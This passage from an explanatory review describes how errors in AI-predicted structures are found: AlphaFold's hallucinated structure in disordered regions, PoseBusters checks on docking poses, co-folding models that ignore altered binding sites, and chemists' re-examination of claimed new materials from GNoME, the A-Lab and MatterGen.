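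A check for implausible geometry would not have found these errors. The predictions fitted the evidence less well than the deposited experimental structures did, but their geometry looked slightly more plausible. On average, 98 per cent of residues in the predictions had a favoured backbone shape, compared with 97 per cent in the deposited structures, and 0.2 per cent of side chains had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5 per cent.

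The sample was also easier to predict than many proteins that biologists study. About 86 per cent of its residues scored above 90, compared with 36 per cent of residues across all human proteins. The figures for the lower bands therefore come from few residues.

### Invented structure in disordered regions

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Like an image generator, it starts from random noise, in this case atoms in random positions. This method produces sharp local detail even when the network has little information about where the atoms belong, so AlphaFold 3 can predict a neat, compact structure for a region that has none. AlphaFold 2 usually showed such regions as long, loose ribbons, which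 users learned to recognise.

To reduce the problem, the developers added AlphaFold 2 predictions to the training data so that the new network would learn to draw ribbons too. They also changed the ranking of finished predictions to favour those with more exposed surface. Some invented structure remains, typically with very low confidence. *AlphaFold 3*, a review from 2025, reports scores often well below 50. Colouring the structure by pLDDT will therefore usually show the warning, which someone looking only at the shape may miss.

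The confidence score sometimes fails to warn of a wrong prediction. Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, compared AlphaFold 3's scores for 72 largely disordered proteins with DisProt, a database of experimental evidence on disorder. They classed 22 per cent of residues as hallucinations, but that figure includes ordered residues that received low scores as well as disordered ones that received high scores. They treated any pLDDT above 70 as a prediction of order and did not examine the predicted shape, so an invented helix with a score of 40 would count as a correct prediction of disorder.

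Some of the high scores may also have been right in a sense. For 45 of the 72 proteins, DisProt had no information on whether the disordered regions ever fold, so the study could not separate invented structures from cases like 4E-BP2. Its more useful result is that the scores hardly changed across 15 predictions per protein, so repeating a prediction would not have exposed the errors.

Abramson and colleagues give a similar example. Cereblon, a protein that some cancer drugs bind to, is open when empty and closed when it holds a drug. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases. Ten predictions of the empty protein were all closed, so they agreed with each other but were wrong, as with the FourCastNet ensemble for Hurricane Lee.

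### PoseBusters

Drug designers want to know a drug's pose, meaning its position and shape when it binds to a protein. Programs that predict this are called docking methods, and researchers usually score them by the root mean square deviation from the pose in a crystal:

RMSD = √(average of d²),

where d is the distance between an atom's predicted and real positions. A pose within 2 Å normally counts as correct. But suppose a drug has 25 atoms, of which 24 are exactly right and one is 5 Å away from its place. The RMSD is √(25/25) = 1 Å, an apparently excellent result, although a bond that should be 1.5 Å long is now at least 3.5 Å.

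Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, present a program that looks for such faults. These are some of its checks.

| Check | A pose fails if |
|---|---|
| Chirality | Part of the molecule is the mirror image of the real one |
| Bond lengths | A bond is more than 25% below the normal minimum or above the normal maximum |
| Flat rings | An atom in an aromatic ring is more than 0.25 Å out of the plane |
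| Clashes | An atom of the drug is closer to one of the protein's than 75% of their combined radii |
| Overlap | At least 7.5% of the drug's volume lies inside the protein |
| Strain | Its energy is over 100 times the average of 50 relaxed shapes of the same molecule |

PoseBusters sets its limits leniently enough that almost every drug pose from a real crystal passes. An earlier study set a stricter strain limit of 7 times the average, which about 5 per cent of real crystal poses would fail. A pose that fails PoseBusters is therefore very likely to be wrong, but a strained pose can still pass.

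The researchers tested five AI methods and two conventional ones, Gold and AutoDock Vina, on 85 well-known complexes. Adding the checks changed the ranking.

| Method | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and plausible |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDock (AI) | 72% | 47% |
| Gold | 67% | 64% |
| TankBind (AI) | 59% | 5.9% |
| AutoDock Vina | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol (AI) | 45% | 12% |

DiffDock fell from first place to third, behind both conventional methods. The AI methods failed in different ways. TankBind often got the stereochemistry wrong, Uni-Mol often got the bond lengths wrong, and EquiBind produced clashes. Conventional programs avoid most of these faults because they bend a drug only at bonds that can rotate and penalise clashes during the search.

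Most of the 85 complexes were in the AI methods' training data. On 308 newer complexes, Vina placed 58 per cent of drugs correctly and plausibly, Gold 55 per cent and DiffDock 12 per cent. The comparison slightly favours Vina and Gold, the conventional programs, because they searched only a region around the true binding site, while DiffDock had to search the whole protein. But the AI methods, unlike the conventional ones, also did worse on proteins that differed from those in their training data.

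Buttenschoen and colleagues then used a physics-based program to relax each drug into a lower-energy shape. This repaired many of the AI poses, though DiffDock still did not catch up. Relaxation can move a nearly correct pose closer to the truth, but it can also make a drug in the wrong pocket look physically plausible, and that pose would then pass every check.

AlphaFold 3 has since overtaken Vina in positioning drugs accurately. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that it placed 80.5 per cent of drugs within 2 Å on the revised PoseBusters set, and 93.2 per cent when given the binding site. Vina, which also needs the site, places about 60 per cent within that distance. These figures count accurately positioned drugs whether or not they pass the plausibility checks. Abramson and colleagues found chirality errors in 4.4 per cent of AlphaFold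 3's predictions on the original set, even after dividing the ranking score by 100 for any pose with such an error.

Drug companies can also run the checks while designing molecules. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) describes design tasks from Sanofi in which every proposed molecule must have a predicted pose that passes PoseBusters. This requirement excludes poses with invalid geometry, but a plausible pose does not prove that the molecule binds.

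### Binding sites altered on purpose

Co-folding models predict the joint structure of a protein and the molecule bound to it. If such a model has learned why a drug binds, its prediction should change when the reasons for binding disappear. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested this on AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

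The researchers began with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed the 11 residues whose side chains touch the ATP and ran each model again. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how much of the time ATP would stay bound.

| Change to the 11 residues | What the models predicted | Time bound in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | ATP in its real position, or close to it | 61% |
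| All to glycine, which has almost no side chain | Same binding position in all four | 42% |
| All to phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | ATP entirely in the site in two models, shifted but still near it in the others | 0% |
| Each to a very different residue | ATP still in the site, with little change | 0% |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP still touches the backbone and has plenty of room. In simulation, it stayed bound 42 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent in the unaltered enzyme. In the last two tests, the simulation rules out binding, and the models were plainly wrong. Several of these predictions had overlapping atoms, which PoseBusters could catch, but the glycine predictions had no obvious clashes.

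CDK2 was in the training data, so the models might have memorized it. The researchers repeated the tests on MEK1, an enzyme outside the training data, with a drug-like inhibitor in place of ATP. Three models still predicted nearly the same pose each time. RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed to place the inhibitor correctly even in the unaltered protein.

AlphaFold 3 then predicted 285 other complexes. Among those with a confidence score above 80, it placed 78 per cent of the molecules within 2 Å of the real pose when the site was intact, and still placed between 42 and 52 per cent within that distance after each of the three alterations. A high confidence score did not distinguish the predictions that failed to account for the change. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) cites a similar test, in which reversing electric charges that should hold ATP in place did not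 substantially lower the confidence either.

Masters and colleagues suggest that the reason lies in the models' input, which includes related protein sequences found by searching databases. A search with 11 of about 300 residues changed probably returns the same related proteins, so most of the input stays the same.

They also altered the bound molecule, adding methyl groups to glucose one at a time so that it could form fewer hydrogen bonds. In the simulations, glucose stayed bound 81 per cent of the time with one methyl group and 6 per cent with two. Boltz-1 left it near the original site even with every group added. Chai-1 moved it away after the first group was added. The researchers describe this as the expected response, but their own simulation suggests that Chai-1 moved the glucose too early.

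Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, and the simulations have errors too, but other studies have reached similar conclusions. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 both have limited accuracy in predicting how a single mutation deforms a protein, especially when the effect is strong. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) cites a benchmark of 2,600 complexes newer than the training data, which found that the models largely memorise poses.

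A model can be useful without having learned the physics. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reviews a test in which Boltz-2 hardly responded to changes in the binding site or the pose. It still had about a 75 per cent chance of ranking a molecule that binds above one that doesn't, compared with 58 to 65 per cent for docking programs. Statistical patterns may be enough when a new drug resembles known ones, but they are a poor basis for predicting whether a mutation will make a virus resistant to a drug, because resistance depends on the kind of change these models tend to miss.

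### What the laboratory adds

An experimental structure includes things that AlphaFold 2 leaves out, such as bound drugs, metal ions and chemical modifications. It can also show which of several shapes the protein takes under given conditions. A biologist can measure binding strength to find out whether the drug binds and how tightly. Repeating the measurement after changing one residue would directly test the predictions for altered binding sites.

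AlphaFold speeds up some of this work. X-ray measurements don't capture all the information needed to calculate a density map, and scientists often recover the rest by starting from a similar known structure. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold predictions have worked as starting points even where every model based on the Protein Data Bank had failed. Scientists can then use the measurements to find errors in the prediction, as Terwilliger and colleagues did.

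Experiments have limits too. Packing in a crystal can change a protein's shape, and flexible loops may not show up. Researchers can also misread good data, as chemists have argued in disputes over new materials.

How accurate a predicted structure needs to be depends on its use. Terwilliger and colleagues point out that an error of 1.1 Å hardly matters when comparing distantly related proteins, whose structures may differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, but could matter a great deal when fitting a drug into a binding pocket.

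| Planned use | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|
| Comparing a protein's overall fold with others | pLDDT mostly above 70 |
| Interpreting how two domains fit together | Low PAE between them, and no sign that the protein has other forms |
| Choosing which drugs to test first | A plausible pose, and a physics-based check of the best candidates |
| Explaining how a drug works, or redesigning it atom by atom | An experimental structure with the drug in place, and measured binding |

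For the third use, Masters and colleagues recommend counting clashes, repeating the prediction from different random starts and then running a simulation. Antibody predictions need particular caution. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* cites a benchmark in which AlphaFold 3, the best model at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, succeeded 47.9 per cent of the time.

Even that rate can be useful if the next step is an experiment. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidate molecules, of which 1 per cent bind, and can test only 100. If it chose them at random, it would find one binder on average. If it used a model that made binders five times as common among the chosen molecules, it would find five on average, and the tests would rule out the other 95.

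## New materials claimed by AI and re-examined by chemists

In November 2023, Nature published two papers on the search for new inorganic crystals, which include battery electrodes, magnets and ceramics. Google DeepMind reported that its neural network GNoME had predicted about 380,000 stable crystals. A group in Berkeley, California, reported that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 predicted compounds in 17 days. Chemists then re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The automatic checks behind both papers could not reliably distinguish a new compound from a known one whose atoms are arranged less regularly.

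### Energy above the hull

GNoME estimates the energy of candidate crystals, and density functional theory, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation, then checks the promising ones. Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) reports that GNoME learned from crystals with up to four elements but could find some with five or six, a task that DeepMind's Ekin Dogus Cubuk said had been difficult for human scientists.

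A crystal is stable only if it can't lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds. Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom relative to the pure elements. A candidate, A₃B, could break up into AB and leftover A. Two of its four atoms would then be in AB and two in pure A, for an average of

(2 × −1.0 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −0.5 eV per atom.

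On a graph of energy against composition, this value lies on the straight line from A to AB. The lowest such lines form the convex hull. A candidate's energy above the hull is its energy minus the hull's energy at the same composition. The A-Lab accepted targets up to 0.01 eV per atom above the hull, while the stability threshold for Microsoft's later model MatterGen is 0.1 eV per atom.

| Energy of A₃B (eV per atom) | Energy above the hull | A-Lab's limit | MatterGen's limit |
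|---|---|---|---|
| −0.55 | −0.05 | Passes | Passes |
| −0.45 | 0.05 | Fails | Passes |
| −0.35 | 0.15 | Fails | Fails |

A candidate's calculated stability depends as much on the competing compounds as on the candidate itself. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), the current version of the A-Lab paper, describes a target, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, that the robots never made. Every attempt produced LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists routinely make LaMnO₃, but the calculation had put it at 0.12 eV above the hull, and this error probably made the target look stable. Among all the targets, the researchers found no clear link between calculated stability and success in the laboratory.

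### Matching X-ray patterns

The A-Lab's robots mix powders, heat them, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing d between its layers of atoms and the X-rays' wavelength λ:

sin θ = λ / 2d.

The instrument records a peak at the angle 2θ. The peak positions show the size and symmetry of the crystal's repeating unit, and the peak heights depend on which atoms are in the unit and where they are.

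A neural network compares the measured pattern with simulated patterns for the target and for known compounds that share its elements. The program runs 100 versions of the network, each with half the connections in some of its layers switched off, and selects the compound that most of them identify. Its confidence is the share of versions that identify that compound. Like AlphaFold's confidence scores, this is the model's estimate of its own accuracy. All 100 versions learned from the same patterns.

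A second program then carries out Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals in the sample until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. The A-Lab counted a synthesis as successful if the target made up more than half of the product. If it didn't, another algorithm proposed a new recipe.

### Four errors in 36 successes

The chemists' objections appeared as a preprint on 8 January 2024, less than six weeks after the A-Lab paper, and were published in March as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The chemists examined 43 products, 41 made by the robots and two that the A-Lab's staff had finished by hand. The A-Lab had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes and seven as partial ones. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 full successes.

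| Error | Number of the 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| The data contain no evidence for the predicted order of the atoms | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database | 3 |

The A-Lab's fit to the X-ray diffraction pattern for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ left several large peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two of the starting materials and two known compounds. They criticise the A-Lab for looking only for evidence that the target was present. They argue that, because so many materials are already known, a laboratory must also test whether known compounds could explain the data just as well.

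Overall measures of fit are a poor guide to whether a proposed structure is correct. A missing peak can rule the structure out, but if the peak is small, its absence hardly changes the score and affects it just as much as a peak of the same size from a harmless impurity.

### Why disorder makes a known compound look new

The most common error concerned disorder, which here means that two elements share the same set of positions at random. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, for example, mix in any proportion. Each metal position in the mixture holds either magnesium or nickel, with no regular pattern.

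Standard calculations can't put three-quarters of a magnesium atom and a quarter of a nickel atom in one position. They give each element its own positions, which usually makes the structure less symmetrical. A program that compares this ordered structure with the known disordered one then treats them as two different crystals.

The calculations also describe crystals at absolute zero, where the advantage of disorder disappears. At higher temperatures, random mixing lowers the free energy for each metal position by

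−kT [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)],

where x is the share of one metal, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. For Mg₃NiO₄, one of the A-Lab's targets, x is 0.25. At 1,000 °C, kT is 0.11 eV and the reduction is about 0.06 eV per metal position. Half the atoms are oxygen, so this is 0.03 eV per atom, or three times the A-Lab's stability limit. An ordered structure can therefore look stable in the calculation and still lose to the disordered one in the furnace.

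X-rays can distinguish the two forms of Mg₃NiO₄. The ordered form has a spacing of 4.20 ångströms that produces a peak at about 21.1 degrees, and in the disordered form this peak vanishes. The A-Lab's sample had no such peak. Its dimensions also matched a simple mixture. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and it was 4.203 in the sample. If the width changes evenly with composition, the nickel share is

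(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26,

close to the intended quarter. The A-Lab had combined the right elements in the right proportions, but the product was a mixture that chemists had studied for years.

In other cases, X-rays are much less useful for telling ordered structures from disordered ones. Five of the targets were lead-antimony oxides in which another metal, such as tin, replaces some of the antimony. Chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered structures produce nearly the same pattern. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would have revealed order lies at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10 degrees.

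Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab probably made three compounds as predicted, but other researchers had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023. GNoME's developers had used a 2021 copy of the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which did not include those reports. They count later discoveries of compounds they had predicted as a success, which is fair because such discoveries are independent evidence that some of the predictions are right.

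Leeman and colleagues based their re-examination on data reconstructed from published graphs, without the instrument's settings, and do not claim that their fits are definitive. For many of the phosphates, they offer only preliminary matches. Their analysis is strong evidence that the A-Lab had not proved its claims, but it doesn't rule out that the lab made some new compounds. They also say that other recipes might still produce some of the ordered structures.

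### The reply and the correction

The A-Lab's researchers replied that the compounds were new to the A-Lab. Leeman and colleagues quote them as conceding that the lab fell short of human standards but calling it "a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made". Leeman and colleagues also reject this claim, because they think the robots did not make the predicted compound in at least 40 of the 43 cases.

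Nature first published the paper as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). The current title has "inorganic" instead of "novel", and the results have also changed.

| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made by the robots | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive from X-rays | | 4 |
| Not obtained | 17 | 17 |

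The number of failures is unchanged, so the missing target must have been one of the original successes. The 36 successes in the corrected text are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined, as their set included the two finished by hand. A one-line summary above the corrected text still gives the old figures and calls the compounds novel.

Szymanski and colleagues now define "new" as absent from the data that the A-Lab used to propose recipes, and acknowledge earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. They refitted all the patterns by hand and say that for the 36 successes, only a model that includes the target fits satisfactorily. They had the original data, an advantage over their critics. But they count a disordered version of the target as the target, so a good fit doesn't show that the predicted order exists.

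Counting a disordered product as a successful synthesis is reasonable if the aim is to make a certain composition. But then an earlier report of the disordered compound means the target was already known. The original paper's claim of novelty depended on treating the ordered and disordered forms as different compounds when searching the database but as the same compound when judging the product.

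### A review of GNoME's predictions

The A-Lab took its targets from another database, the Materials Project, and used DeepMind's GNoME data only as a cross-check, so the lab's errors don't show how good GNoME's predictions are. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined those predictions directly in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, reading the first 250 entries in a public selection and then picking 10 at random from the full list of 384,870.

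They found that each of the 10 corresponded to a known structure, usually a more symmetrical one. This is a small sample. If a quarter of the whole list had new structures, the chance of drawing none in 10 would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. A known structure can also hold a new combination of elements, so the result doesn't mean that chemists had already made all 10 compounds.

Many entries had the same problem as the A-Lab's targets. In TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄, for instance, terbium, holmium and thulium have separate positions, but these rare-earth metals are so alike that they would almost certainly mix. The crystal would then have the same structure as known compounds with three rare-earth atoms for each cobalt atom.

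Cheetham and Seshadri also compared the symmetry of the whole list with that of known crystals, which is a simple way to find a systematic fault. The two most common symmetry types in the ICSD each account for about 8 per cent of its structures, but for only 1.6 and 0.7 per cent of GNoME's. The four most common types in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry and together account for about a third of its structures. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks such a centre, and it accounts for about 1 per cent. A difference this large would have justified an investigation before publication, although the test can't show which entries are wrong.

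Another 41,667 entries, about 11 per cent of the list, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. Most of these compounds would have little practical use, and a program could remove them in seconds.

Cheetham and Seshadri found no strikingly new compound in either list, though they expect the full list to contain some. They consider the approach sound because the predicted proportions of elements are generally credible. They mainly object to DeepMind's claim of "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". They would call the entries proposed compounds rather than materials, since nobody has shown what most of them could be used for.

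### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

MatterGen generates crystals from random arrangements of atoms, much as AlphaFold 3 generates protein structures. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) took the disorder problem into account. They compared each generated crystal with 850,384 ordered structures and 117,652 disordered ones, using a method designed to match ordered structures with their disordered versions, and classed 61 per cent of the crystals as new. They had one predicted crystal, TaCr₂O₆, made in a laboratory and obtained a disordered version.

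In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that this product was essentially a known compound, TaCrO₄, as he had in a November 2025 talk (Juelsholt, 2025). Chemists first reported TaCrO₄ in 1971 and determined its disordered structure in 1972. The two structures look different as drawn, but they match when one is rotated by 90 degrees. TaCrO₄ was in MatterGen's reference data, and ordered versions of it were in the training data.

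TaCrO₄, however, has one chromium atom per tantalum atom, while the predicted compound has two. Juelsholt refitted the X-ray data and found about 1.3 chromium atoms per tantalum atom, with the rest of the chromium in a chromium oxide impurity.

| | Zeni and colleagues | Juelsholt |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium atoms per tantalum atom in the main compound | 2 | 1.3 |
| Chromium oxide impurity, by weight | 2% | 10% |
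| Chromium atoms per tantalum atom in the whole sample | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The last row follows from the two above it. Both totals are close to 2, so measuring the whole sample's composition would hardly show who is right. A measurement on single grains would be more useful.

Juelsholt traces the difference to a setting in the original fit that left the atoms with no thermal motion, which is physically impossible. A program could reject such a value automatically. His own fit matches the data better, but it needed a correction for an instrument whose details he didn't have. He accepts that his composition may be wrong too.

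Even if the original composition were right, Juelsholt would not call the compound new, because tantalum and chromium oxides were already known to mix over a wide range of proportions. A new proportion can still matter if it has better properties. MatterGen was used to find a material that resists compression, but the product's measured resistance was 169 gigapascals, lower than the 181 for TaCrO₄.

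Juelsholt found no other known compounds among the published predictions, except some iron oxides that Zeni and colleagues had themselves identified as probably disordered. MatterGen also generated more than 2,000 crystals that chemists had already made but that were missing from its training data. This case therefore doesn't show that MatterGen mostly repeats its training data.

Specialists can spot proposed crystals that are versions of known materials before publication. For the preprint *MatterGen* (2023), the developers reviewed ten randomly chosen crystals from one task and two they wanted to highlight. They recognised one of the highlighted crystals, Re₃Ir, as an ordered approximation of a known alloy.

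### The order and cost of checks

A laboratory could run the fastest checks first and use the slower ones only on the candidates that pass. In this table, the robotic synthesis rate comes from the A-Lab's 57 targets in 17 days, and the other times per candidate are rough assumptions.

| Check | Time per candidate | For all 384,870 | For 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate search | 10 seconds of computing | 45 days on one processor | 17 minutes |
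| Disorder calculation | 200 processor-hours | 77 million processor-hours | 20,000 processor-hours |
| Robotic synthesis | About 7 hours | 314 years in one laboratory | 30 days |
| Refinement by a specialist | 1 working day | 1,750 working years | 100 working days |
| Independent synthesis | 10 working days | 17,500 working years | 1,000 working days |

A search for duplicates has to cover disordered compounds and allow for different descriptions of the same crystal. The A-Lab searched a handbook and data from more than 24,000 publications for matching compositions. Such a search misses Mg₃NiO₄ if earlier papers describe the mixture only in general terms. No database is complete, and the ICSD lacks a disordered form of another A-Lab target, MgCuP₂O₇, that chemists reported in 1990.

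A laboratory can check for disorder with simple chemical rules first and save the full calculation for doubtful cases. A program could treat all the rare-earth metals as one element, and zirconium and hafnium as another, then repeat the duplicate search. This would take little more time than the first search and would catch crystals like TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄. The A-Lab already had rules for which metals could swap places, but it applied them after synthesis, when the predicted structure didn't fit the data.

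Even if these searches removed 90 per cent of GNoME's list, one A-Lab would need about 31 years to try the rest. A laboratory therefore also has to choose the candidates most likely to be useful, as drug designers do when they can test only a few molecules.

A specialist should measure each product's composition and compare its X-ray pattern with the predicted structure, a disordered version of that structure, and mixtures of known compounds. If each specialist analysed one sample a day, a laboratory would need three or four of them working every day to keep up with the A-Lab. Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory that has to wait for human analysis may be no faster than a traditional one.

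Independent synthesis by a second laboratory makes sense only for the few compounds that the first intends to announce as new. If the second laboratory only repeated the recipe and the same X-ray analysis, it could make the same known compound and misidentify it in the same way. Where X-rays can't identify the compound, the second laboratory should use a different method, such as neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some elements that scatter X-rays similarly.
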